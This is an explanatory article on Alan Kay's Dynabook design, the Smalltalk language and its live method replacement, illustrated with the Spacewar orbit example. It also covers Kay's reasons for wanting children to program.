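# Alan Kay's Dynabook and AI-assisted programming

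## What was the Dynabook?

The Dynabook was a design for a portable, notebook-sized personal computer that the American computer scientist Alan Kay proposed in 1972. Kay worked at Xerox PARC, Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California. He wanted both children and adults to own the machine, and he expected them to write and change their own programs whenever they liked, roughly as people write and cross things out on paper. In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages*, Kay (1972) asked readers to treat the proposal as science fiction, though he thought that falling prices and shrinking parts almost guaranteed that much of it would come true. Nobody could have manufactured the machine that year, because the screen did not exist and the proposed price was a small fraction of what the cheapest computers cost.

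### Computers in the 1960s

In the 1960s, most people who needed a computer handed their program to a trained operator and waited hours or days for the result, as the Computer History Museum notes in *IBM 7090 Data Processing System*. The operator ran programs in batches, and according to the museum's *Interactive Computing*, even a small change meant repeating the whole cycle. Wesley Clark, an engineer who built an early single-user computer called the LINC, recalled that people at MIT knew the computer only as a big IBM machine in a sealed room, "not as a tool, but as a demigod" (quoted in Nielsen 2015, *Notes on the Dynabook*).

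The reason for this arrangement was that computers were so expensive that leaving one idle seemed worse than leaving a programmer idle. The trade magazine Sponsor (1964) reported monthly rents of $2,700 to $115,000 for IBM's new System/360 family. A year later IBM (1965) announced the desk-sized 1130, its first computer to rent for under $1,000 a month. The PDP-8, a successful small computer from the same year, sold for $18,000, according to Time's *Core Memory*.

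The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought this was backwards. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander trying to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then produces a sheet of paper 20 feet long. By then the battle is over. Licklider had also tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs, converting other people's figures. He wanted a computer to do that work while the person was still thinking, so that the two could work on a problem together before it was fully defined.

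A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit waiting for one person. Licklider's answer was time-sharing, in which one machine switches quickly among many users. In 1962 he became the first director of the computing office at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he could fund it. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, recounts that he emphasized time-sharing systems there. Decades later Kay, in *What is a Dynabook?*, summed up Licklider's vision as interactive computing for all people, everywhere. The 1960 paper was narrower. Its users were scientists, engineers and military commanders, and Licklider expected specialists to keep operating the computers in business offices.

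### From Sketchpad to a cardboard model

Kay entered this world in the fall of 1966 as a graduate student at the University of Utah, where the head of the project gave every newcomer the same thesis to read, *Sketchpad* (Sutherland, 1963). It described a program, running on a room-sized computer, that let a person draw directly on the screen with a light pen. The user could define a symbol and place copies of it around a drawing, and changing the definition changed every copy. The user could also point to two lines, press a button, and have the program make them parallel. Sutherland used the system to find the forces in the members of a truss bridge. A drawing in Sketchpad was therefore a working model, and the user made it without writing any words except labels.

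Early in 1967 Douglas Engelbart came to Utah with a film projector. Engelbart ran a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute, and his oNLine System, or NLS, combined linked documents, graphics and several panes on one screen, and let people work on the same material together. He showed it to the wider profession on December 9, 1968, in a 90-minute live demonstration in San Francisco that ran on a computer 30 miles away, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's Great Demo*. It was also the first public showing of the mouse. Kay wrote in *The Early History Of Smalltalk* that he adopted many of Engelbart's ideas at once. But he found that although NLS users could define their own commands, the scheme kept putting them into states they had to back out of before doing anything else.

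Kay's own first attempt was the FLEX Machine, which he began in 1967 with Ed Cheadle, a hardware engineer at a local aerospace company. Cheadle wanted a small computer for professionals who were not computer people. While they worked on it, Kay thought again about Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that chips would keep getting exponentially denser and cheaper. If Moore was right, millions of personal machines would one day replace a few thousand institutional ones. No programmer could foresee what each of a million users would need from their software, so Kay concluded, without relying on any theory of education, that the users would have to do most of the tailoring of their tools and some of the building.

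The language that Kay (1969) developed for the machine in his doctoral thesis could extend itself to suit its user better. According to Müller-Prove's *Flex Machine and Dynabook*, parts of the system ran on other computers, but the desktop machine never came about. In *Personal Computing* (1975), Kay judged that much of the work on the early systems succeeded as computer science but lacked the expressive power to be useful to an ordinary person.

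Two visits in 1968 changed Kay's plan. At a conference at the University of Illinois, he saw the first flat-panel display, a one-inch square of glass and neon gas in which individual spots lit up on command. He spent the rest of the conference calculating when the FLEX Machine's circuits would fit on the back of such a screen, and arrived at the late 1970s or early 1980s. Later that year he visited Seymour Papert and his colleagues, who were teaching schoolchildren in Lexington, Massachusetts, to program in LOGO, a language made for children. Engelbart had thought of the computer as a vehicle for the mind. Kay came to see it as a medium, something people think and express themselves in, as they do in writing. He reasoned that people can wait until high school to learn to drive a vehicle, but that they need to start using a medium in childhood.

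On the flight home, Kay decided that children should not have to sit at a desk to use a computer. He drew a cartoon of a boy and a girl learning physics from a game they had programmed themselves, on two small machines with a wireless link. Then he built a hollow cardboard model and poured in lead pellets to find out how heavy the machine could be, and concluded that it should weigh less than two pounds.

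At PARC, Kay's model of the Dynabook served as a research plan. When members of his group asked him what to do next and he had no strong idea, he pointed at the model and told them to advance that. In May 1972, a Xerox executive refused him the money for a few small prototypes. Kay presented the Dynabook paper at a computing conference in Boston that August.

### The 1972 design

The paper opens with a short story in which two nine-year-olds in a park rewrite their own space game. Meanwhile, one child's father, on a plane, goes through business files he copied onto his Dynabook that morning. Kay expected much of the machine's use to be private like this, with owners communicating mostly with themselves, as they do in a notebook. The Dynabook also had to be better than books and printing in some ways without being much worse in others, a test Kay thought no display device then on sale could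 pass.

| Part | Kay's figure | What existed in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 12 × 9 × 1 inches, under 4 pounds | A cardboard mockup |
| Screen | Liquid crystal, about 1,024 × 1,024 points, at least 4,000 characters | The technique, but no panel of even 512 × 512 |
| Working memory | 8K words of 16 bits | Chips of 1,024 bits on sale, of 4,096 bits announced |
| Storage | One million characters (about 500 book pages) on removable tape | Suitable cassettes, with a wait of about 10 seconds for a file on battery power |
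| Processor | One chip, or at most two | Such chips for under $100 |
| Price | $500 | A "smart terminal" with screen and tape drives for about $6,000 |

Kay suggested that the Dynabook could have a thin keyboard with no moving parts, or no physical keyboard at all. In the second design, the screen might cover the whole surface and display the keys, with four strain gauges under the corners to locate each finger press.

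Kay counted one processor chip, sixteen memory chips and four more processor chips to handle input and output. At $14 each, these 21 chips come to $294. That total depends heavily on the memory. Each memory chip had to hold 8K bits, twice as much as the largest anyone had announced, and at the announced price per bit, Kay estimated that the memory alone would cost about $460. The list leaves out the screen, tape drive, batteries and case. A $500 price would leave $206 for those parts, with nothing for assembly or profit.

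Kay proposed to sell a portable computer for less than one month's rent on an IBM 1130. When IBM (1965) announced the 1130, it charged $695 a month for a version with 4,096 16-bit words of memory, half of what Kay wanted, and offered an expansion to 8,192 words.

Kay chose a price of $500 because a color television cost about that, and he looked to school budgets to pay for every child's machine. American schools spent an average of $850 a year on each child, including $90 to $95 on buying and maintaining books. If a Dynabook replaced the books and lasted at least 40 months, it would free about $300, which was still $200 less than the price. Kay suggested giving the device away, like a loose-leaf binder, and selling the cassettes and files that went into it. But schools would have had to buy those from the same book money, so they would still have been short. Kay also had a tactical reason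 for caring so much about handsome type on the screen. He thought it would be easier to slip the machine into schools as a replacement for textbooks than to explain to school boards what was really good about it.

Kay acknowledged three main weak points, which he called "handwaves": the flat, low-power screen, which did not exist but seemed possible; how much a machine with 8K of memory could do on its own, which nobody had yet simulated; and the price. He was more confident about size, weight and power, and he considered the software ideas at least five years old. In 1992, Kay wrote part of his history of the project on an airplane, using a five-pound notebook computer with a crisp flat screen that sold for under $700 by the end of that year. He thought it exceeded the Dynabook in some quantitative respects but fell slightly short in some qualitative ones.

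### Six conditions

A Dynabook is therefore more than a cheap, light laptop because of what its owner can do with the programs. Programmers write a program as source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read and edit and that the computer translates or carries out. Kay assumed that owners would write this code themselves.

People can now also program by making requests to a language model, an AI system trained on text and code that produces text or code in response. A coding agent is a language model that can also edit files, run programs, read the errors and try again with little supervision. Licklider saw the appeal of something like this in 1960, when he observed that people give computers step-by-step instructions but give one another goals, and that people find goals more natural.

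Kay never listed the requirements for a machine to count as a Dynabook, but six can be put together from different parts of his 1972 paper.

1. The owner owns the machine. For Kay "personal" meant that the computer belonged to its user, hence the price of a television. He also imagined that one of the first programs an owner wrote would be a filter to remove advertising.

2. It works anywhere, without a central computer. Kay wanted people to be able to use it in the woods. It could connect to a library and copy what the owner wanted, but it ran its own programs. To a colleague's idea of portable terminals with a radio link to a shared computer, he answered that this was fine for inverting large matrices and no good for animation.

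3. Its language is close to the owner's own concepts. Kay thought that a language with features for everybody was impossible, and he asked for a very simple one that could still express a great deal. He offered no measure of closeness, which makes this the hardest condition to check.

4. It responds at once. The owner types an instruction and the machine carries it out, with no operator and no batch in between.

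5. Every part can be redefined. Kay wanted to build the whole system out of objects, small units with their own memory and behavior, and to let the owner redefine any of them in terms of others. Even his design had a floor, though. To save working memory he put the interpreter, the program that carries out the owner's instructions, on a read-only chip.

6. The owner learns by making things. This was the purpose of the project, and no specification could guarantee it. Kay compared the Dynabook to a piano, which can be a toy, a tool or an endless pleasure, and which in unenlightened hands is "a terrible drudge".

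## How could a child change a program while it was running?

A child could change a running program in Smalltalk, the programming language and environment that Kay's group at Xerox PARC built from 1972 as the Dynabook's software. Smalltalk stored a program's code separately from the things in the program, such as the spaceships in a game, and the computer looked up the code each time it ran it. If a child replaced a piece of code in the middle of a game, the game carried on from where it was with the new code. Programmers now use the term "live programming" for changing a program while it runs and seeing the effect at once.

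### Adding a sun to Spacewar

Two nine-year-olds, Beth and Jimmy, change Spacewar while it is running in the story that opens the 1972 paper. Spacewar was a real game in which two players steered ships around a screen and tried to destroy each other. Stewart Brand (1972), in *SPACEWAR*, reported that on any night hundreds of computer technicians in North America were playing it on their employers' machines. The usual game had a sun whose gravity pulled on the ships. A careless player could fall into it, but according to masswerk.at a good player could use it, because a ship in close orbit follows an ellipse instead of a straight line and is harder to hit.

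Beth wrote her own version a few weeks before the story begins, and it has no sun. A ship drifts in a straight line until its pilot turns it around and thrusts the other way. Beth has just won again and finds the game too easy, so Jimmy bets that she couldn't win in orbit around a sun. He points out that a ship goes faster and faster while its pilot holds down the thrust button, just as a falling rock does. Beth decides to treat gravity as an extra jet pointed at the sun. She types the change, and her ship starts to fall, but not toward the sun. Jimmy sees that the program has to add speed toward the sun wherever the ship is.

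Kay does not print Beth's code, but a mistake like hers is easy to reproduce. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0) and the ship starts at (100, 0), moving up the screen at 5 units per step. Because the sun is to the left, the program subtracts 1 from the ship's horizontal speed at every step. After 14 steps the ship is at (−5, 70), and the program is still pushing it left even though the sun is now almost directly below it. The rule fails for an orbit because the direction of the pull changes constantly. It would work well enough for a falling rock, since "down" hardly changes during the fall.

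The children don't know how to work out that direction. All their earlier drawings and animations used relative instructions, which need no fixed point on the screen. Their teacher, Mr. Jacobson, sees what they are missing but sends them to the school's electronic library instead of telling them. There Beth finds that the problem becomes easy if she puts the sun at "zero" and subtracts a little from the ship's horizontal and vertical speeds, depending on where the ship is. The Dynabook lets her try a wrong rule and see at once that it is wrong, but she learns about coordinate systems from the library, after a hint from her teacher.

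In the simplest reading, her final rule subtracts one hundredth of the ship's position from its speed at each step, then moves the ship.

| Step | Horizontal speed | Vertical speed | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | (100, 0) |
| 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 5 − 0 = 5 | (99, 5) |
| 2 | −1 − 0.99 = −1.99 | 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 | (97.01, 9.95) |

Beth never has to calculate an angle. When the ship is to the left of the sun, its horizontal position is negative, and subtracting a negative number pushes the ship back to the right. After 15 steps the ship is almost directly above the sun, at about (2, 50), and after about 63 steps it is back near its starting point. The ship swings up to about 100 units from the sun horizontally and about 50 vertically, with the same rhythm in both directions, so it traces an ellipse with the sun at its center.

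Under Beth's rule, the pull gets stronger as the ship moves away, like the pull of a stretched spring. Real gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the sun's pull is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. That same year, Kay explained in Rolling Stone (1972), the magazine that carried Brand's article, how to build a cheap Spacewar with an inverse-square pull. It used a $700 analog computer kit, with two layers of circuits to produce the pull.

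A child can compare the two laws by starting the same ship from the same place and giving both suns the same pull at 100 units. The inverse-square pull is then 10,000 divided by the square of the distance.

| | Beth's rule | Inverse-square rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pull at 200 units | 2 | 0.25 |
| Pull at 100 units | 1 | 1 |
| Pull at 50 units | 0.5 | 4 |
| Position of the sun | Center of the ellipse | A focus, near one end |
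| Closest approach | About 50 units | About 14 units |
| Speed at that point | About 10 | 35 |
| Time for one lap | About 63 steps | About 27 steps |

The figure of 14 comes from two quantities that stay constant in an exact orbit. Distance times speed is the same at the farthest and nearest points, here 100 × 5 = 500, so the speed at the nearest distance *r* is 500/*r*. Half the square of the speed minus 10,000/*r* is also constant, here 12.5 − 100 = −87.5. Substituting 500/*r* for the speed gives 87.5*r*² − 10,000*r* + 125,000 = 0, whose solutions are 100, where the ship started, and about 14.3. Beth's program would not draw this orbit correctly in whole steps, because when the ship was only 14 units from the sun it would move 35 units in one step and jump past the bend. She would need much smaller steps.

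A child who tried both rules would see little difference at first, since the ships are only about 0.03 units apart after two steps. If the ship starts at a speed of 10 instead of 5, both rules keep it on nearly the same circle, so the child would have to try a slower or faster ship to tell them apart. The child could also time the laps. Under Beth's rule, every orbit takes about 63 steps, whatever its size. The outer planets take much longer to go around the sun than the inner ones, so a child who looked up the lengths of their years would know that Beth's rule doesn't match the real sun. But distance times speed is about 500 at the nearest and farthest points under either rule, because it depends only on the pull pointing at the sun, not on the pull's strength.

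### Objects, messages and the saved image

Beth changes the rule for moving a ship and leaves everything else in the game alone. Kay's paper set out four principles for a language that would make this possible:

1. The language needs one uniform idea of what an object is, how to refer to it and how it can act on other objects.
2. Several objects may be active at the same time, so the language needs a concise way to coordinate them.
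3. Simple rules should govern how objects receive messages and return results.
4. The owner should be able to redefine every object in terms of other objects.

An object in Smalltalk is a bundle of stored values with a link to the code that acts on them. One of Beth's ships would hold its position and its two speeds. Other parts of the program send the ship a message, a named request such as "step", instead of changing these numbers directly. The ship's own code determines what happens next. Even arithmetic works this way. In 3 + 4, the number 3 receives the message "+ 4" and returns 7.

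A class describes all the objects of one kind. It holds their methods, the pieces of code that handle each message. All the ships in a game belong to the class Ship and share one copy of the code for moving. When a ship receives the message "step", Smalltalk follows the ship's link to its class and looks up "step" in the class's method dictionary, a table that pairs each message name with a method. If the name is missing, Smalltalk tries the more general class that Ship inherits from, and so on up to the class Object, from which all the others inherit.

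This design began in the fall of 1972, when Kay told two colleagues, Dan Ingalls and Ted Kaehler, that he could define the most powerful language in the world in a page of code, and they told him to prove it. He spent two weeks of early mornings on the problem. Ingalls then wrote a working version in BASIC within days, and he later built every major version of Smalltalk that the group produced. In his history *The Evolution of Smalltalk*, Ingalls (2020) explains why Kay cared so much about messages. A system's complexity grows with the number of parts if no part depends on the insides of another, but with the square of that number if every part can depend on every other.

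In the first version, Smalltalk-72, each class had a single piece of code instead of separate methods. That code read each incoming message word by word and determined how to respond, which was very flexible but very slow. Smalltalk-74 gave each class a list of message names with a method for each, so programmers could redefine one method without making existing objects invalid. Smalltalk-76 added inheritance and a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run quickly. Smalltalk-80 refined that design for release outside Xerox.

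Kay's paper also proposed to do without separate files and an operating system. The machine would suspend everything its owners were doing when they left and resume it when they came back. Smalltalk-72 did this by copying the computer's entire memory, including the picture on the screen, to a removable disk. Programmers call such a copy an image. A ship that was halfway around the sun on Friday would still be halfway around on Monday, which, as Ingalls notes, mattered for students who might be away from the computer for several days. The Computer History Museum's website now has a simulation of the original computer running a Smalltalk-72 image that someone saved more than 40 years ago.

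### One edit in Smalltalk-80

Suppose Beth's game is running in Smalltalk-80. Before the edit, her method for moving a ship only adds the speeds to the position. She opens a browser, a window that lists every class and its methods, finds "step" in the class Ship, and types two new lines at the top. In present-day notation, the method now reads:

```
step
    xSpeed := xSpeed - (x * 0.01).
    ySpeed := ySpeed - (y * 0.01).
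    x := x + xSpeed.
    y := y + ySpeed
```

When she accepts the change, the compiler translates this one method into bytecodes, compact instructions that a program called Smalltalk's virtual machine carries out. The result is a new method object. Smalltalk then changes one entry in Ship's method dictionary so that the name "step" refers to the new method instead of the old one.

Each ship still has its position, its speeds and its link to the class Ship. A fraction of a second later, the game sends "step" to Beth's ship again. Smalltalk looks up the name, finds the new method and runs it, and the ship begins to curve from wherever it was. So does every other ship in the game, because they all share the class. According to Ingalls, replacing a method usually takes a second or two, even in a system with thousands of methods.

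Most programmers have worked differently. Jakubovic, Edwards and Petricek (2023) describe the classic arrangement as a programming language, a text editor and a compiler that turns the text into a program to run. The running program is separate from its source code. To add a sun, Beth would stop the game, edit the text, compile it and start again with both ships in their opening positions. If her mistake showed only when a ship was above the sun, she would have to fly there again after every attempt to fix it. Ingalls thought the worst effect was the interruption to the person's thinking. He did not claim Smalltalk was the first system to avoid this, since two older languages, APL and Lisp, already let people change a program in place.

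The most famous live edit in Smalltalk took place in 1979, when Steve Jobs and other visitors from Apple came to PARC for a demonstration. Jobs said he didn't like how the text jumped as it scrolled, and asked whether it could move smoothly. Kay recalls that Ingalls found the relevant methods, made fairly major changes and had the text scrolling smoothly in less than a minute. Ingalls had written much of the system, so the episode shows how quickly Smalltalk could accept a change, but not how quickly a child could work out which change to make.

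### Where live editing breaks

Live editing preserves the program's current state, including the effects of earlier mistakes. When Beth's wrong rule has sent her ship off in the wrong direction, correcting the rule does not undo this. The ship continues from its current position and speed, and Beth has to reset it herself or start a new game.

Some edits also change what an object has to store. Rolling Stone printed a Spacewar program by Kay that has no sun and stores one speed and one direction for each ship. Beth's rule needs a horizontal speed and a vertical speed. If she started from Kay's program, she would have to add two slots to the class Ship while ships with the old layout were still flying. Smalltalk-74 could not reshape existing objects. Smalltalk-80 rebuilds them with the new layout, but the new slots start as nil, an object that stands for "no value". At the next step the program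 would try to subtract a number from nil, which has no method for subtraction, and the game would stop with an error. To prevent this, Beth would have to calculate the two speeds from the old values before that step. For example, a ship with speed 5 and direction 90 degrees needs a horizontal speed of 0 and a vertical speed of 5.

When a method is missing, Smalltalk packages up the failed message and opens a debugger instead of crashing the whole system. The debugger is a window that shows where the program stopped and the values it was using. The programmer can correct the method and let the program continue.

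Changing a method that is already running causes a different problem. For every method in progress, Smalltalk keeps a record called a context, which contains the method itself, the point reached in it and any temporary values. If Beth replaces a method that is halfway through, the old copy therefore runs to its end, and only the next message uses the new one. The delay isn't visible with a short method like "step". But in Kay's printed program, each ship has a main procedure that repeats forever, moving the ship, firing a torpedo if the player has pulled the trigger, checking for crashes and drawing the result. In a Smalltalk game with the same structure, Beth could change how a ship moves at any time, but changing the repeating method itself would have no effect, because the computer would never leave the old copy. She would have to stop that method and start it again, though she could keep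 the same ships.

While working on Smalltalk-74, Kay and Ingalls took one afternoon to devise a way around most such loops, which they called loopless programming. One central scheduler did all the repeating, and each window on the screen only had to respond to three messages: one when it might take control, one on every round while it had control, and one when it was about to lose it. They wanted simpler code for handling the mouse and keyboard, but the design also suited live editing, because every round began with a new message and therefore with the latest version of the method.

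The most serious failures came from the fourth principle. An owner who can redefine everything can also break the tools needed for repairs. In Smalltalk-76, each window checked whether the mouse was inside it by sending a message to a rectangle, which compared two points on the screen. The method for comparing points was ordinary Smalltalk code that anyone could edit. A faulty replacement could stop windows all over the screen from responding to the mouse, including the window needed to fix the mistake.

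Smalltalk limited the damage in some common cases. In many older systems, one large routine printed every kind of value, so a beginner's mistake in it could crash the whole system. In Smalltalk each class had its own printing method, and a mistake in a new class affected only the objects of that class. For worse accidents, Ingalls and Kaehler made Smalltalk-74 save a complete copy of itself at regular intervals. When someone cried out after a fatal error, an experienced user nearby would shout "Quick, boot and resume!" By Kay's account the latest copy was never more than a few seconds old, so they had to restart before the next save stored the damage permanently. Programmers also kept their code in separate text files and could recover it from them after a crash.

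### The interim Dynabook

Smalltalk needed a computer with a good screen for each user, and in 1972 Kay's group had none. After the Xerox executive refused to pay for prototypes, Kay still had about $230,000, which he planned to spend on minicomputers and displays for experiments with children. In September two PARC engineers, Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, asked whether he had any money and offered to build his machine. Thacker had bet a colleague that he could make a computer in three months. He began on November 22, and the first machine was working in early April 1973. It became known as the Alto, though Kay's group called it the interim Dynabook. Kay's money paid for 15 of them at about $15,000 each, 30 times his target price for a Dynabook.

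| | Dynabook, 1972 design | Alto, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A notebook under 4 pounds | A cabinet with a separate screen, keyboard and mouse |
| Screen | About 1,024 × 1,024 points | 606 × 808 points |
| Working memory | 16K bytes | 128K bytes, with about 20K free under Smalltalk-72 |
| Removable storage | About 500 pages, on tape | About 1,500 pages, on disk |

The Alto tested Kay's guess about memory. It had eight times as much as his design, but the screen used half of it, and the operating system and Smalltalk's interpreter used much of the rest. That left about 10K words for the user's work. Ingalls judged this barely adequate for teaching and too little for serious text editing, graphics or system programming. The largest program anyone wrote in Smalltalk-72 was about 20 pages long, because no more would fit.

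Kay's paper had suggested a remedy: keep most of the program on tape or disk and bring parts of it into memory when needed. Ingalls and Kaehler built such a system, called OOZE, for Smalltalk-74. When they explained the plan to Lampson, he said they would never get it to work, but OOZE gave them about 50 times more room, over a megabyte in all.

The Alto was also slow. Ingalls estimates that Smalltalk-72 ran about 50 times slower than other languages at PARC. Refreshing the screen took up much of the computer's processing time, so the group sometimes blanked it to speed up a program. Even so, they often made several changes to a program in a minute, and could finish an experiment before colleagues using faster languages. Smalltalk-76 was more than ten times faster. It had about 50 classes in 180 pages of source code, including the windows, editors, painting tools, files and printing, so one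 person could read the whole system.

In *Personal Dynamic Media*, Kay and Goldberg (1977) wrote that there should be no noticeable pause between cause and effect. They compared the machine to a flute, on which a one-second delay before each note would be absurd. They applied the idea to pictures as well as programs. Owners could draw their own letters and see them immediately in a page of text. In SHAZAM, a Smalltalk program for making animated films, an artist could redraw any picture in a sequence while the film was playing. By then, more than 200 people had used the interim Dynabook, including children at a local junior high school where the group set up a center.

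The NoteTaker was the closest the group came to a portable Dynabook. It ran a version of Smalltalk-76 on Intel's 8086 chip. It worked on batteries, and several members of the group used one on an airplane, but Kay admitted that it was too heavy for a lap. The group built about ten before Xerox declined to continue.

### Squeak and Etoys

Smalltalk became faster and cleaner after 1976, but around the time Kay left PARC in 1980, he was shocked to realize that no child had programmed in any version since Smalltalk-76 appeared. By then, the method replacement that works neatly in Smalltalk-80 was a tool for professionals.

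Squeak, which Kay, Ingalls and their colleagues released in 1996, was partly an attempt to return to the earlier aim. It is a version of Smalltalk that runs on many kinds of computer, and it could run music, animation and live programming together. The Alto could only do these separately, because it needed special low-level code to play music or show animation at full speed and had too little memory to hold both sets of code at once.

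Squeak also let its users change more of the system. Earlier versions of Smalltalk had virtual machines written in code specific to one computer, but Squeak's was written in Smalltalk, so a programmer could read and alter it with the same tools as any other program. To run at a useful speed, however, the virtual machine had to be translated into C, a language that most computers can compile, so a programmer who changed it had to compile the result and restart before the change took effect.

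Etoys is a system for children inside Squeak. A child draws an object, such as a spaceship, and opens a panel that lists its properties and commands as tiles. The child drags tiles together to make a script and can set it to run repeatedly. Beth's rule would take a few tiles that change the ship's two speeds according to its position. She could alter the 0.01 while the ship was in orbit and watch the path change. Each script is a Smalltalk method. When a child changes a tile, Squeak compiles a new version of that method and replaces the old one in the dictionary.

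## Why did Kay want children to program the computer?

Kay believed that children learn by building rough working models of the world. A program is also such a model, but a child can run it, see where it goes wrong and repair it. Programming therefore lets a child work on her own ideas, which is hard to do while they stay in her head. In 1972 Kay built this argument from the work of the psychologists Jean Piaget and Jerome Bruner, the sociologist O. K. Moore and the mathematician Seymour Papert. He also relied on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's claim that people who become fluent in a medium start to think differently, though his paper barely mentions McLuhan.

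### A model that a child can run

Piaget spent his career studying how children reason. Two of his ideas appealed to Kay as a computer scientist. One was that a young child's knowledge is a collection of separate procedures for getting things done, which need not agree with one another. The other was that children pass through stages of thinking in a fixed order, though at different ages.

In an experiment of Piaget's, an adult pours water from a squat glass into a tall, thin one while a child watches. A young child will say that the tall glass holds more. Bruner repeated the experiment, then hid the tall glass behind a card. The same child now said that there couldn't be more, because where would it come from? The child went back to the first answer when Bruner removed the card, and switched again when he put it back. Kay told this story in *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (The Machine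 that Changed the World, 1990) because he thought Bruner had drawn the more useful conclusion, which was that people have several ways of knowing the world at once, through action, images and symbols, and that these are poorly connected.

Piaget's procedures looked to Kay like algorithms. Real programs are often as informal and inconsistent as a child's ideas, so he thought programs would suit children better than axioms and proofs. A program also has an advantage over an idea in the head because the computer carries it out exactly as written, including any mistakes.

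In 1990 Kay gave the example of someone who imagines a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. That person can soon write a simulation of it, and the planets won't stay in orbit. Beth's spaceship from the 1972 story shows why. If the ship starts 100 units from the sun, moving sideways at speed *v*, and the pull there is 1, then the pull at distance *r* is 1,000,000/*r*³. The ship's sideways motion tends to carry it away from the sun with a strength of 10,000*v*²/*r*³, which also weakens with the cube of the distance. Whichever is stronger at the start therefore stays stronger. At a speed of 10 the two balance and the ship circles. At 9 it spirals into the sun after about 23 steps, and at 11 it never comes back.

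Kay then told the interviewer that only the inverse-square law gives orbits. That is wrong, because Beth's own rule keeps her ship in orbit at any sideways speed. The mistake helps his argument, since the claim sounds plausible and anyone who believed it could discover the error by running her program for a minute.

### Who should program whom?

A child who is bored, or afraid of looking stupid, won't experiment much on any machine. Kay turned to Moore for the conditions in which children do experiment. Moore had built a "talking typewriter" with which very young children learned to read and write. At first, a graduate student behind a wall acted as the machine. Moore thought that children can stay with a subject for a long time if they can change roles. They tire quickly of being the patient listener, and also need to act, judge and play. They need a private place to try things without reproach,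 even if they sometimes face a serious test in front of other people. What they learn should help them learn the next thing. The environment should respond at once, so that they can form a picture of themselves from its responses.

Programming on a Dynabook would meet these conditions fairly well. A child writes a game, plays it, decides it is too easy and changes it. Nobody else has to see the version in which the ship flew the wrong way, and the code that moves the ship can go into the next game.

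Much educational computing at the time had the computer program the child. It followed "programmed learning", a method that drew largely on experiments with rats and pigeons. Kay headed his discussion of it with a question from Papert: "Should the computer program the kid, or should the kid program the computer?" He objected that a child is not a scaled-up pigeon. He wanted to count "Sistine-Chapel-Ceilings/Lifetime" rather than the right answers per test that others counted.

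Kay thought children needed practice, because ambitious work takes great skill, but they also needed a reason to practice. He compared painting, where a beginner can finish a picture and enjoy it, with the violin, which gives a beginner little satisfaction for many months. He thought school arithmetic was even worse, because children could use multiplication only to solve the problems in the book. Papert's pupils, by contrast, needed multiplication to change the size of their animations.

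Piaget's stages also limited what Kay expected programming to teach. He thought that forcing later-stage material on children who weren't ready might be worse than useless. Schools were then teaching young children about coordinates, although Piaget's experiments suggested that they could not yet grasp them. Children that young were good at relative ideas, such as whether one thing encloses or connects to another. Papert therefore gave them a "turtle", a small robot that moved relative to its own position, as a child does. In Kay's story, Beth is nine and ready to go beyond relative instructions and learn about coordinates, so her quick success is little evidence of what the computer could do for a child who wasn't ready.

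Kay took a plan for the whole system from Bruner. *User Interface* (Kay, 1989) sums it up in the slogan "Doing with Images makes Symbols". The mouse was for doing, the icons and windows were the images, and Smalltalk supplied the symbols. People would start with their hands and eyes and work toward programming.

It is doubtful how much of the design came from psychology. Andy Matuschak, who also designs software for learning, writes that he wants to believe new ideas about thinking lead to new interfaces, but Kay's examples don't persuade him. Kay himself said that Piaget had not helped him much with the interface, and that Bruner's theory was more useful for confirming a good idea than for producing one. The first practical design took his group about five years and trials with hundreds of people. The design worked best in the parts that came before programming. In 1990, when millions of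 people were using mice and windows, Kay called the symbolic part the least successful thing the group had done.

### Reading and writing a medium

Kay thought programming should be for everybody because he saw the computer as a medium like writing. A tool, such as a pen, only helps people work in a medium. In 1984 he wrote that the computer "is not a tool, although it can act like many tools", since it can imitate any other medium and be the basis of new ones. The value of building and correcting models does not explain why everybody should program, because children also do this when they learn chemistry, and few people think that everyone must become a chemist.

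Kay took from McLuhan the idea that a medium changes its users. Readers can get a message out of print only after absorbing print so thoroughly that it no longer gets in the way, and by then they think differently. On this view, the printing press helped create modern science more by changing how readers thought than by multiplying books. Kay admitted that much of McLuhan's writing was "obscure and arguable", but it led him to ask what kind of thinker a child would become after growing up with a simulator and being able to try out and compare the points of view of past ages.

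Kay compared programming with writing. He said a literate person can both read a medium, which means using what others have made in it, and write it, which means making things for others. Writers of print produce arguments that "demonstrate and convince", while writers of programs produce processes that "simulate and decide". In his interview for The Machine that Changed the World, he added a third requirement, familiarity with the different styles of a medium, since a Shakespeare play and an essay call for different kinds of reading. He also observed that nobody talks about "il-medicine", because medicine is a job for professionals, and that illiteracy became a problem only when ordinary people could have learned to read.

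The comparison led Kay to politics. In *Afterword*, his 2013 commentary on the Dynabook paper, he quoted an 1820 letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that if the people seem too unenlightened to govern, the remedy is to educate them, not to take away their power. Kay thought such an education should produce citizens who could reconcile different points of view. Some media are better suited to this than others, and he liked McLuhan's remark that people can argue about many things with stained-glass windows, but not about democracy. In *Revealing the Elephant*, Kay (1996) described the US Constitution as a set of principles for building a complicated structure whose parts are people, so readers cannot follow it as a story. He cited studies in which fewer than 5 percent of American adults had learned to think fluently in such forms.

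Programs are useful here because they can show how such a structure behaves. "Programming is a form of arguing," Kay said in Educom Review's *Alan Kay* (1999). He also described science as a public forum for debugging other people's ideas. Two people who disagree about a fishing quota, for instance, could each write a program showing how they think the fish breed, run both, and look for the assumption they disagree on. Kay conceded, however, that powerful general ways of arguing with computers did not yet exist.

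### Does debugging a program improve anything else?

Kay wrote in 1972 that the merits of teaching algorithmic thinking were "undeniable", but he gave no measurements. Programmers can learn from a program that an idea is wrong only when it does something they didn't expect. Beth's first rule surprised her, but her final one kept the ship in orbit as she wanted, so she would have to compare her program with observations of the sky to find out that real gravity is different.

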